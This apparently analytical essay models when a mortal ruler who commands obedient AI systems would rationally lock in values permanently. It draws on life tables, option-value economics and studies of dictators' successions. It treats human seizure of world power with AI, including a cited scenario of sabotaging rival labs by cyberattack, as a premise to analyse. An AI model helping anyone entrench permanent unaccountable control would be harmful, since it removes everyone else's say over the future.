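# Mortality, life extension and time preference in a ruler's decision to lock in values early

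## What choice does the ruler face, and why would death matter to it?

Value lock-in is an event after which the values guiding a society are very unlikely to change. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced AI could make lock-in possible for the whole world at once, and that one person or a small group might end up with the power to cause it. Such a ruler could lock in values early, fixing the long-term future according to their current views. Or they could defer, keeping the important choices open until they, or humanity at large, have thought for much longer about what is good. A ruler who defers may die before this thinking ends, leaving the decision to someone else.

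Suppose a 72-year-old ruler has AI systems that run the army, the police and most of the economy, and obey every order. No rival state or faction remains. The ruler holds firm views on religion, how families should live, what people owe to animals and who should settle other planets, and could have the AI systems enforce all of them permanently. But the ruler also suspects that some of these views are wrong, as some of their grandparents' views were. The ruler asks their advisers how long it would take to work out carefully what the future should look like, and they say it would take decades.

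The online essay *So you've taken over the world* starts from nearly the same situation. Its protagonist heads an AI project that pulls a few weeks ahead of its competitors, cripples their research with cyberattacks to avoid an estimated 25% chance of everyone dying, and soon has enough capable robots to control the world. One of the main dangers the essay lists is that everything now depends on one person, and a stroke could ruin that person's judgement and the future with it. The 72-year-old faces the same danger more gradually.

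### The long reflection

The advisers are proposing what moral philosophers call the Long Reflection. Toby Ord used the term in *The Precipice* (2020), where he proposed that humanity, once safe from extinction and collapse, should take its time to consider which of its possible futures is best before committing to any of them. William MacAskill, another philosopher, had used the term in interviews two years earlier. He once imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and another time spoke of a million years, which he argued is still a short delay for a civilisation that could last vastly longer.

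Much of the case for waiting rests on how badly earlier generations would have chosen. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending Ord's idea, points out that people who set out for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that people who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation. It suggests that people today would take factory farming. A ruler also can't count on getting the answer roughly right, because moral theories that sound alike can disagree about nearly everything at a large scale. One example comes from population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the galaxy holds a trillion minds with welfare of 0.5 each, totalism scores the result at plus 500 billion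 and the critical-level view scores it at minus 500 billion. A ruler who picks the wrong theory here would build something close to the worst available outcome while aiming for the best.

One reader of the essay replied that humanity might die out while it deliberates, and that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against experience, including in ethics. He wants people to reflect and expand into space at the same time. His point about experience has some force, but it is a stronger objection to armchair reflection than to keeping choices open, since a ruler could let many societies try different ways of living without making any of them permanent. The risk of dying out matters less in the 72-year-old's case, where no rival threatens and the AI systems are loyal. The ruler's own death is the event that threatens to cut reflection short there.

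### Two definitions of lock-in

Ord distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe, in which the world is permanently left without people, without civilisation, or with a civilisation in a terrible form. He describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". A ruler who enforced a cruel creed forever would bring about the third kind of catastrophe.

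*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, defines lock-in by how predictable the future is rather than by what anyone is able to do. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial chance. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who knows far more than we do and has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course. The report also defines a "global value lock-in", before which powerful actors might come to hold many different values, and after which they all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any will leave it. This lock-in must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily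 forever, and make a large difference to how good the future is.

The two definitions differ when the ruler entrusts a creed to an AI system that could change it but never will. Under Ord's wording, whether this is lock-in depends on whether the AI system counts among those who have the option to change the creed. Under the predictive definition it is lock-in, since the creed's fate was open before the order and close to certain after it. MacAskill makes the same point about human rulers in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People in power could change their minds and reshape society, and some of the cases that most deserve the name of lock-in are ones where they won't. For the 72-year-old, this means lock-in needs no decree. If the imaginary observer would bet heavily that a ruler with secure power will never change course, and neither will whoever follows, then much of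 the future is already settled.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their test does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess from the settled opinion of a thoughtful society that has already considered the alternatives and remains willing to hear more. The ruler has to choose between these two, so timing needs a separate criterion. A lock-in is early if it happens before the reflection is finished.

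### Holding power without fixing values

Discussions of lock-in often conflate power entrenchment, which means making one's hold on power secure, with locking in values. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses "lock-in" for a state in which key facts about society stay in place indefinitely, and his examples include both who is in power and which ideologies dominate. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that in some cases the developments that concentrate power also let its holders lock in their views. But a ruler can entrench their power while remaining undecided about almost everything else.

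MacAskill describes how a world government's leaders could extend their rule in stages. They first make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. At first they might only keep power, and entrench particular laws later. He calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". He also grants that a global dictator might later give up power or reflect at length, though he thinks extensive reflection becomes less likely under a dictatorship. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly describe how lock-in could happen gradually through institutions. An institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, so a group reluctant to commit itself could first make society stable in other ways, then grow surer of its values over hundreds of years. They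 connect this to Ord's long reflection and add that the same process could take place when only a few people hold power.

That would let the ruler secure power now, think, and decide later, but only while the ruler lives. If nothing but the ruler's change of mind can alter the order, it becomes fixed when the ruler dies, unless the right to change it passes to an heir, who would then decide. The same report allows that almost nobody might want to build an ultra-stable institution without being free to revise its goal. A ruler with a long life ahead has good reason to keep that freedom. One who expects to die soon has much less reason, since other people would do most of the revising.

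The ruler can also choose between permanent and provisional commitments. *So you've taken over the world* advises against long-term commitments where they can be avoided, and recommends that any unavoidable one come with a "release valve", a way to reverse it if, say, a large majority of people come to see it as a mistake. The ruler could ban a class of weapons for twenty years, or adopt an interim constitution with a set review date. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that if lock-in is coming anyway, it should favour open-minded and exploratory values, and that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

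A dying ruler can make a provisional choice only by trusting someone else with the power to revise it. If only the ruler can revise it, the choice becomes permanent when they die. If the heir can, the outcome depends on the heir. If a large majority can, the ruler has to trust the majority's judgement over decades the ruler will not live to see.

### The argument from mortality

Put together, the case for early lock-in runs like this:

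1. The ruler cares what happens after their own death.
2. The ruler expects to die before the reflection ends.
3. The ruler expects whoever takes over to choose worse than the ruler would by acting on present views.
4. The ruler has no reliable way to bind the future except by acting now.

So the ruler has a reason to lock in their present views while still alive. The strength of this reason depends on how likely death is and how much good the reflection would have done. But if any of the four conditions is missing, the prospect of death gives the ruler no reason to lock in their views early.

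Actual rulers have often met the first condition. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of gods other than Aten and gave his monuments names that promised they would stand forever, and people sometimes called Nazi Germany the Thousand-Year Reich. These examples are reason enough to ask what such a ruler would do with the means to succeed.

The other three conditions resemble a list that MacAskill draws up for another purpose. He writes that people have never been able to control the long-term future because they die, cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent their goals after their deaths. He expects technology to remove all of these limits. In the argument from mortality, it has removed only some of them. The ruler can already make a creed permanent but cannot yet live long enough to finish the reflection or trust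 anyone else to finish it.

The argument doesn't apply to a purely selfish ruler, who wants only comfort, admiration and safety while alive and so loses nothing if a successor overturns every law after their death. Such a ruler may still entrench their power, and MacAskill expects that motive to grow if lifespans become indefinite, because they would enjoy power for much longer. But that gives them a reason to keep power, not to care which values outlast them. Other rulers fall between the selfish ruler and the idealist because they care about one particular thing after their death, such as a dynasty, a church or their own name. They have a reason to protect that one thing early, and could leave the rest of the future open.

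Someone aged 40 with the same powers and advisers might wait out the decades of reflection. So might a ruler of any age if AI shortened the reflection to a few years, or if medicine postponed death far enough. A small group differs from a single ruler because its members die one at a time and the survivors can choose each replacement. The group may well outlast the reflection, but its later members may not share the founders' views, so the concern for a group is recruitment rather than death.

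If a ruler dies early, the conclusions they would have reached after decades of thought are lost whether or not they locked in their values. The successor's choice should therefore be compared with the ruler's present views, which the ruler already suspects are mistaken. A ruler who trusts a daughter or a deputy to carry on thinking may reasonably expect better from them than from their own first guess. So may a ruler who believes that most people, after enough thought, arrive at fairly similar ideas of what is good, a possibility that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave open. The fear of successors is strongest when the ruler pictures an heir with hostile values. MacAskill shows that people with opposing creeds can share this fear: a liberal might think it reckless to leave society open to a fascist takeover, and a fascist would not want to risk the regime falling to liberal democracy. Because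 anyone can reason this way, the reasoning is no evidence that a particular creed deserves to be permanent.

The last condition contains two claims. One is that acting now binds the future, which has been false, or nearly so, for every ruler up to the present. The other is that only a fixed creed can do this, because an order to keep thinking would not outlast the ruler. The argument therefore fails for a ruler who can protect the process of deliberation. *AGI and Lock-in* describes groups so unsure of what they want that they would leave the question to later people and make permanent only the conditions for good deliberation. *So you've taken over the world* advises its protagonist to choose a council of people they look up to on the first day, give it a quick constitution, and make sure it takes charge unless the plan changes within a month. Councils can betray their founders, as heirs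 can, but a ruler who trusts AI systems to enforce a creed for a thousand years needs some special reason to doubt that the same systems could protect a deliberation for fifty.

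## When does the prospect of dying make early lock-in the better bet?

The prospect of dying gives a ruler a reason to lock in values early, but the chance of learning something better is a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely the ruler is to live until the reflection is finished, how much the reflection would improve the choice, and how bad a successor's choice would be. A small model, made for this report, illustrates the tradeoff. Apart from the death rates, its inputs are made-up numbers chosen to show how the answer changes.

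### The model

Let the future that the ruler would create by locking in their present views be worth 1 to them. A future they think worthless is worth 0, and one they think worse than nothing has a negative value. If the ruler defers, survives the reflection and then acts on its conclusions, the future is worth 1 + g, where g is the gain from reflection. If the ruler dies first, a successor decides, and the future is worth s. When the chance of surviving is p, deferring is worth on average

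p(1 + g) + (1 − p)s.

Deferring is the better bet when this exceeds 1, which happens when

p > (1 − s) / (1 + g − s).

The rule is equivalent to pg > (1 − p)(1 − s). The left side is the ruler's chance of living times what they would gain by living, and the right side is their chance of dying times what they would lose to the successor.

In the base case, g = 0.5 and s = 0.2. If locking in now is worth 1, locking in after reflection is worth 1.5, and a successor's future is worth 0.2. By waiting, the ruler could gain 0.5 or lose 0.8, so waiting is the better bet only if the ruler's chance of survival is above 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615.

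To turn this into years, suppose that the ruler's chance of dying per year, m, never changes. The chance of surviving a reflection of T years is then exp(−mT), life expectancy is 1/m, and the longest reflection worth waiting for is

T = (1/m) × ln(1 + g/(1 − s)).

A ruler of 72 might expect to live another 13 years, which makes the limit 13 × 0.486, or about 6.3 years. If the advisers' period of reflection lasts 20 years, this ruler has a 21% chance of living to the end of it. Deferring is then worth only 0.48 on average, so the ruler does better by locking in their present views.

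The limit on waiting is proportional to life expectancy. The other two inputs matter only through the ratio g/(1 − s), which compares what reflection would add with what a successor would destroy. If the ruler trusts the successor more, so that s rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the limit rises from 6.3 years to about 16. If the ruler hates the successor so much that s = −1, it falls to 2.9 years. A ruler who expects to learn little, with g = 0.1 and s = 0.2, should wait no more than 1.5 years. If s is 1 or higher, the ruler can wait any length of time, because they expect the successor to do at least as well as they would today.

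### Actual death rates

A person's chance of dying within a year is fairly low at 72 and climbs steeply afterwards, so a constant rate that gets the life expectancy right exaggerates the risk of dying in the first few years. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on deaths in 2023, gives a man of 72 another 13.3 years on average, close to the figure above. But his chance of dying within a year is 2.7%, and it doesn't reach the 7.4% that a constant rate implies until he is nearly 83. Of 68,539 men alive at 72, 44,998 are still alive at 82 and 41,922 at 83. The share still alive falls to the 61.5% needed in the base case after about 10.9 years.

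| Case | Chance of survival needed | Longest wait, constant death rate | Longest wait, 2023 life table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (g = 0.5, s = 0.2) | 62% | 6.3 years | 10.9 years |
| Trusted successor (s = 0.8) | 29% | 16.3 years | 17.8 years |
| Hated successor (s = −1) | 80% | 2.9 years | 6.5 years |
| Little to learn (g = 0.1) | 89% | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |

The correction matters most when the ruler should wait only a short time, because the constant rate is least accurate in the early years. It does not justify decades of reflection. Only 19% of 72-year-old men live another 20 years, so waiting that long would be the better bet only if the successor's future were worth at least 0.88.

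With the base-case values, a woman of 72 can wait about 13 years, a man of 85 about 4, and a man of 40 about 37. So the 40-year-old could reflect for three decades, but the 72-year-old should not begin a reflection that long.

A ruler would have better doctors and more enemies than the average American, so the table's death rates may not fit. The table also covers only deaths, but a stroke or dementia could end a ruler's reflection years before they died. Adding a 2% annual risk of losing their judgement or their power lowers the limit in the base case from 10.9 years to 8.3.

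### Waiting as an option

Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land without knowing how much later generations would value it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected to studies that treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. They showed that when a choice can't be undone and people will learn more about its consequences, preserving the land has a value beyond its expected benefits, because society can still develop it later. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the idea to business, treating the chance to invest in a project like a financial option, a right to buy that the holder need not use yet. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a firm should wait until a project is worth double what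 it costs.

The gain from reflection, g, comes from finding out which creed is right before enacting one. Suppose the ruler is 60% sure of their creed and gives the remaining 40% to a rival creed. Enacting the right one makes the future worth 1.5, and enacting the wrong one makes it worth 0.25. Enacting the favoured creed today is then worth 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1, while enacting the rival is worth 0.75. Comparing only these two numbers favours acting at once, but it leaves out the option of reflecting first. A ruler who first found out which creed was right would get 1.5 either way, so g = 0.5, as in the base case.

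The result also depends heavily on the ruler's confidence. If the ruler is 95% sure and the wrong creed is still worth a sixth of the right one, g falls to about 0.04 and, by the life table, a 72-year-old man can justify a wait of less than two years. In the model, overconfidence shortens the wait much as old age does. It is probably easier to correct, since advisers can show a ruler how many equally confident people turned out to be wrong.

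The early results on waiting apply most cleanly to all-or-nothing choices, and economists have argued about how far they extend to choices of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than most had recognised, though it can fail when people strongly want to keep their well-being even from one period to the next. It holds when information is worth more to those who have kept more options open, which seems true of a ruler who hasn't yet committed to a creed. The question is less settled for a ruler who could make a little more of their creed permanent each year than for one who must lock in everything or nothing.

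A society that leaves a valley wild can still decide what to do with it in a hundred years, through people not yet born, but a ruler loses the option to decide at death, on a date nobody knows. The option then passes to a successor who may use it for other purposes. Death therefore puts a deadline on an option that would otherwise be worth keeping, and s measures how much the option is still worth once the successor holds it. A successor who continued the reflection in good faith would preserve most of that value.

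### Politicians who bind their successors

Elected governments face a milder version of the ruler's problem, because they expect to lose office to people with other aims. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows a higher-spending government will replace it. By cutting taxes and borrowing, it leaves its successor with debts to service and less room to spend. This makes taxes too low now and too high later, which wastes resources. A government that is stubborn enough, meaning it cares more about the level of spending than about this waste, borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power. Spending ends up between what each government would have chosen if it had been in office throughout.

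The same reasoning predicts that a left-wing government facing defeat will instead pay off debt to make it easier for its successor to spend. In a rival model that Alesina and Tabellini published the following year, governments disagree about what to spend money on rather than how much to spend, and both sides borrow more when they expect to lose.

Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested the two predictions on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. He estimated each government's risk of defeat from how often its municipality had changed hands. Compared with governments of the same side that were certain of staying, right-wing governments certain of losing ran up 15% more debt and left-wing governments certain of losing ran up 11% less. This fits Persson and Svensson's model but not the rival one. The main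 doubt is whether municipalities that often change hands also differ in some other way that affects debt. After controlling for factors such as population and inherited debt, he found no statistical sign of lasting differences between municipalities, which reduces this doubt but does not remove it.

Debt has only a weak influence on a successor. The political scientist de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, studied a stronger method, in which a group in power protects its programme so that opponents can't undo it. He built on Terry Moe's argument that American interest groups, knowing they will lose power, impose rigid rules on the agencies they create. These rules make the agencies work worse but protect them from the next government. Moe's examples included environmentalists and the Environmental Protection Agency. De Figueiredo pointed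 out that environmentalists had rarely held power before and so had little hope of holding it for long.

In de Figueiredo's model, two groups compete indefinitely, and in each period one of them comes to power by chance. A group whose programme runs alone gets 1, a group whose programme isn't running gets 0, and if both run, each group gets some amount between 0 and 1. The group in power can cancel its rival's programme. The first time it takes office, it can also insulate its own programme, which then survives forever but yields only a fraction of its full value. Groups with poor electoral prospects are the most willing to accept this loss of value.

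For example, suppose that two programmes running together are worth 0.5 to each group, that a payoff one period later is worth 90% as much, and that the rival cancels whatever it can and never insulates its own programme. A group that holds power nine times out of ten should then insulate only if its programme keeps at least 95% of its value. That threshold falls to 32% for a group that holds power one time in ten, and to 18% for a group that will never return to power.

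A dying ruler is like a political group that will never return to office. De Figueiredo also found that two groups which expect to alternate in office can leave each other's programmes alone without insulating them, because each can punish the other later. A dead ruler can't punish anyone, so a dying ruler can't rely on that threat to restrain a successor.

Protecting a policy from later reversal works in the American system because many people can block a new law, which makes old laws hard to repeal. De Figueiredo notes that it works badly in parliamentary systems, where whoever wins can pass what they like. By that logic, absolute power is a poor tool for binding successors, since a successor who inherits it can undo whatever the ruler did. AI systems that kept enforcing a dead ruler's orders against the successor's wishes would change this, and the case for early lock-in depends on them.

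In both theories and in the ruler's model, an incumbent will give up more to bind a replacement when the replacement is more likely and disagrees more with the incumbent. But the politicians in these theories already know what they want, so for them g is zero. To bind their replacements, they accept an inefficient tax system or a clumsy agency, whereas the ruler gives up the chance to find out that they were wrong. We therefore can't use the theories to judge whether 0.5 is a sensible value for g, or 11 years a sensible wait.

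### Better by whose standards?

The gain from reflection is hard to measure partly because reflection may change the values a ruler uses to judge it. Some of what a ruler learns will be about how to achieve their current goals. For example, they may discover that a policy meant to reduce poverty would increase it, which they would count as a gain both now and later. But a ruler who now cares most about individual freedom might also become convinced, after twenty years of study, that religious duty matters more. They would then consider the change progress, though their present self might consider it a disaster.

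If the ruler counts gains by present standards, the possibility of such a conversion lowers g. Suppose there is an 80% chance that reflection leads to a future worth 1.5 by those standards and a 20% chance that it leads to one worth 0.5. The average is 1.3, so g is 0.3, and the 72-year-old man's limit falls from 10.9 years to 8.3. A ruler who regards every future change of values as corruption can expect no gain from reflection and should lock in today, however long they expect to live.

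By the later self's standards, g could be very large. By today's standards, the generations that might have made slavery permanent had far more than half to gain by waiting. A ruler who accepts this may want to defer to the later self's judgement in advance, as a patient might accept a diagnosis they can't follow. That seems reasonable if the ruler's values change because of argument and evidence, but much less so if they change because of old age or decades of flattery. The ruler therefore has to estimate beforehand which kind of change is likely. No formula can settle that estimate, and two rulers with the same health and the same successor could reasonably disagree about it.

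### One number for every successor

The model also reduces everything that might happen after the ruler's death to one value, s. This is legitimate for a ruler who cares only about the average outcome. An s of 0.2 could represent either a mediocre successor who would certainly waste most of the future's potential, or a three-in-four chance of a decent successor worth 0.8 and a one-in-four chance of a tyrant worth −1.6.

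A ruler who fears a dull successor can do little except find a better one. If the fear is of a tyrant, a narrow permanent rule might be enough, such as a ban on mass killing that AI systems would enforce against any future government. If the ban raised the value of the tyrant's future from −1.6 to 0, s would rise to 0.6 and the 72-year-old man's limit would rise from 10.9 years to 14.5. The ruler would have locked in only the ban, which is probably the thing they are least likely to regret, and gained about three and a half years to think about the rest. This may give a frightened ruler most of what they want from early lock-in while giving up much less.

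A ruler who waits can also raise s by training an heir or setting up a council, and lifting it from 0.2 to 0.8 adds about seven years to the limit. But s also depends on how the ruler dies. A ruler who dies of natural causes probably leaves power to the person they picked, while one who dies in a coup leaves it to the killer. How much of a ruler's programme usually survives a change of ruler is an empirical question, and the answer affects the result more than any refinement of the algebra.

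### Deciding again each year

So far the ruler has decided once, then either survived to the end of the reflection or died before it ended. An actual ruler could reconsider every year and would know more each time. Someone who dies in the eleventh year of a twenty-year reflection has usually learned something in the first ten, and could have acted on it.

To allow for this, suppose the gain comes gradually. Reflection could add at most 0.5, the ruler has 90% of that after 20 years, and each year adds less than the one before. On each birthday the ruler compares what another year would add with the expected loss from dying, which is the chance of dying that year times the value that death would destroy. At 72, another year adds 0.054 and the expected loss is only 0.023, so the ruler waits. By 76, another year adds 0.034 and the expected loss is 0.038, so the ruler stops and locks in the best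 view they have reached. Waiting four years has given them 37% of the possible gain and raised the expected value of the future from 1 to about 1.07. Under the all-or-nothing version of the model, the same ruler facing a 20-year reflection would have locked in on the first day.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has worked out a closely related problem. He asks when humanity should launch a superintelligence, judged only by the interests of people now alive. Waiting lets safety researchers reduce the chance that the launch kills everybody. Meanwhile people go on dying, at a rate that leaves the average person 40 more years, and a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400. If the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at rate r, and the death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best time to wait is

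(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

With a constant death rate and a worthless successor (s = 0), the ruler's gradual problem has the same solution, except that m₁ disappears and the share of the best achievable future that the ruler's present views would miss replaces p₀. That share is a third when g can reach 0.5.

Bostrom finds that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and that both very fast and very slow progress favour launching early. These results also carry over to the ruler's decision. The 72-year-old ruler stops reflecting after two years if reflection yields 90% of its gain within one year, and after four if that takes 20 years. If it takes 50, the ruler stops after one, because each year of reflection adds too little to justify the risk.

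Bostrom concludes that people who can run safety tests along the way should choose a policy instead of fixing a date, launching if the tests go well and waiting if they don't. The ruler could likewise stop reflecting early if reflection keeps confirming their first opinion, but should continue if it keeps producing surprises.

The yearly version still assumes that death comes without warning. Many people learn that they are dying months or years ahead, and a ruler who does can lock in their current best view before dying. The choice passes to a successor only if the ruler dies with no time to act. If one death in five is like that, the ruler in the example keeps thinking until 83 instead of 76 and gets 72% of the possible gain. If every death came with warning, the ruler would have no reason to lock in before the diagnosis. The relevant risk is therefore sudden death or sudden incapacity,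 which may be much lower than the death rate in the life table.

This is the most serious weakness in the argument from mortality, because it undermines the claim that an ageing ruler must choose now. It has limits, though. Illness can damage a ruler's judgement before anyone admits it, and people at court may have reasons to hide the signs. A ruler who is frightened and in pain is also a poor judge of what should last for a million years. A coup gives no warning and produces the worst kind of successor. An order written in advance to take effect at death would cover some of these cases if AI systems could be trusted to carry it out.

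A ruler who reconsiders lock-in every year might never commit to it. Bostrom raises this worry about launching superintelligence. If waiting always makes sense for the generation in charge, each generation can put off the launch, and he thinks the danger is greater where a single actor dominates. Endless delay is a loss in his case because people go without the benefits of the technology. It may not be a loss in the ruler's case, since nobody needs a permanent creed to live well. A line of rulers who each kept the question open and passed it on in good order would lose nothing by never answering it. But a single successor who had no doubts would end the delay by locking in values.

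## How much of a ruler's programme survives a change of ruler?

Hundreds of dictators and kings have died in office, which gives us evidence for estimating the successor value, s. Most of it concerns whether the regime survived. The ruler also needs to know how much of the programme survived, because successors can keep a regime in power while dropping much of what its last leader wanted.

### Why rulers leave the succession open

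Few autocrats choose a good successor and prepare them for the job, and *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) explains why. An autocrat depends on an elite, such as generals and ministers, and rewards them for loyalty. If the autocrat names no heir, the elite can't tell whether the next ruler will keep rewarding them, so they prepare for a fight and may start it early. A named heir, however, gains a motive to seize power and, as supporters gather, the means. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

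In 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev, president of Kazakhstan for 29 years, handed the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and kept control as chairman of the Security Council. Tokayev renamed the capital after him. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of the chairmanship and arrested some of his most powerful allies, and later that year he restored the capital's old name. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) call early handovers of this kind rare, and add that Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

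Economists who model succession reach similar conclusions. Li, Yu and Zhang show in *Designated Succession* that rulers appoint heirs only while they can still remove them. In the model of *The Successor's Dilemma in Authoritarian Regimes*, a weak heir can't keep the regime going, while a strong one looks like a threat and tends to lose the position. The ruler therefore has most reason to fear the heir best able to continue the programme. But a named heir also helps to keep other challengers away, an effect that *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* describes as a barrier.

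Leaving the succession open makes a ruler safer but the programme less likely to survive. This suggests that many autocrats care less about the world after their death than their monuments imply. For a ruler who cared only about the long-term future, a coup by a trusted heir would be a fairly small loss, since the same person would end up in charge either way. However, an heir willing to overthrow the ruler may not hold the values the ruler thought they did.

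### What an heir costs

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, or inheritance by the eldest son, gives the heir less reason to depose the ruler. A brother or a general is often about the ruler's age and may not outlive him, whereas a son "is wise to simply wait for his father to die". Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election by the elite and with agnatic seniority, under which the throne passes to the ruler's next brother. They counted a monarch as deposed if people in his own state murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

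The first three columns of figures below are theirs. Dividing the share deposed by the average reign gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed. The last column adds that risk to the life table for the 72-year-old ruler, using the base-case values g = 0.5 and s = 0.2.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Yearly risk of deposition | Longest wait at 72 |
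|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years | 0.7% | 10 years |
| Election | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years | 4.0% | 6.5 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years | 6.3% | 5 years |

The gap between the succession rules could have another cause, since perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same states, and still found monarchs about 66% less likely to lose the throne in any given year under primogeniture than under election. This reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because a state might have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were growing stronger for other reasons.

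A ruler can use these rates to judge whether a good heir is worth the danger. Suppose naming someone close to the ruler's own age raises s from 0.2 to 0.8 but brings the 6.3% yearly risk associated with agnatic seniority. The 72-year-old could then wait about 11.5 years, compared with 6.5 years with no named heir and the risk associated with election. This assumes that s is 0.8 even if the heir seizes power. If s were only 0.2 in that case, the limit would be a little over six years, and naming the heir would gain nothing. A patient heir with the low risk associated with primogeniture would allow about 17 years.

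Primogeniture selects a patient heir, whether or not that heir agrees with the ruler or is competent. Kokkonen and Sundell found signs that states adopting it were at first more likely to lose their kings to foreign enemies, perhaps because it put inexperienced people on the throne. Its advantage came after two or three centuries. A much younger heir also has more decades to change their mind.

The papacy, an elective absolute monarchy, avoids the crown-prince problem differently. A pope does not name an heir, but he appoints cardinals who will elect his successor. Pope Francis, who died in April 2025, had appointed about four-fifths of the cardinals who elected Leo XIV the next month. Leo's first major document, published that October, completed a text on the poor that Francis had begun. But a pope's choice of electors does not guarantee that his programme will survive. Francis was himself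 elected by cardinals whom his two predecessors had appointed, and in 2021 he reversed Benedict XVI's decision to allow wider use of the Latin Mass.

### Regimes usually outlive their rulers

Dictatorships usually survive a dictator's natural death in office, even though naming an heir can be dangerous and leaving the place empty can invite a fight. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue that death in office is one of the few changes of leader that does not create an opportunity for regime change. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, they report that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. When a regime did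 collapse after a death, a new dictatorship followed 70% of the time.

The comparison with coups is a little unfair, because people who stage a coup want change, whereas a dictator who dies in bed has kept the elite's loyalty to the end. The 72-year-old ruler's power is secure, so the higher figures, for dictators who die in bed, are the relevant ones. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain these figures by the elite's interests. People who have done well under the old leader want to keep their privileges, which a public fight would put at risk, so they quickly agree on a replacement.

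That explanation also shows why the figures overstate how much of a ruler's programme survives. The elite want a successor who will protect their positions, and may not care whether that person shares the dead ruler's beliefs. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz call a regime intact if the same group holds power under the same rules for governing, whatever it uses that power for.

Five years is also a short time by the standards of lock-in. Between the first year and the fifth, the regimes in the study ended at a rate of a little over 3% a year. If that rate had continued, only about one in six would have lasted fifty years.

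### The same regime with a different programme

Joseph Stalin died in March 1953 after 26 years in power. That month, his lieutenants announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, who had risen under Stalin, denounced his crimes in a speech to the party, and in 1961 the party removed his body from the mausoleum on Red Square. By Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's definition, the same regime stayed in power throughout and lasted until 38 years after his death.

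Stalin's successors kept one-party rule, state ownership of industry, collective farms and control of Eastern Europe. They gave up mass terror and the worship of Stalin. If he valued terror only as a means of building a socialist great power, most of what he wanted outlived him by decades, and s was fairly high. If he cared most about his own name, s was close to zero within ten years. The value of s therefore depends on which parts of the programme the ruler wanted for their own sake, as well as on which parts survived.

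The Chinese Communist Party has held power continuously since 1949, so it counts as a complete success by the measure of regime survival. But after Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping moved the economy towards markets and dismantled the collective farms on which Mao had staked his reputation.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied dictators who had ruled for twenty years or more and found that repression tended to ease in the five years after they left, most of all where power had been highly personal. They suggest that this may be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. The easing is therefore weak evidence that successors have different values, since the old ruler might also have reduced repression if they had felt safer.

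North Korea looks like the contrary case. Power passed from Kim Il-sung to his son Kim Jong-il in 1994, and to Kim Jong-il's son Kim Jong-un in 2011. The family's rule, the one-party state and the cult of the founder have all survived both successions. Kim Jong-il's roughly two decades as heir probably helped the first time. But Kim Jong-un has dropped one of the founder's central aims. In January 2024 he declared that reunification with the South was no longer possible and called for his father's monument to reunification to be torn down. The dynasty has been most faithful in preserving its own hold on power, which is power entrenchment and offers less reassurance to a ruler who wants a creed to last.

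### Deaths that come at random

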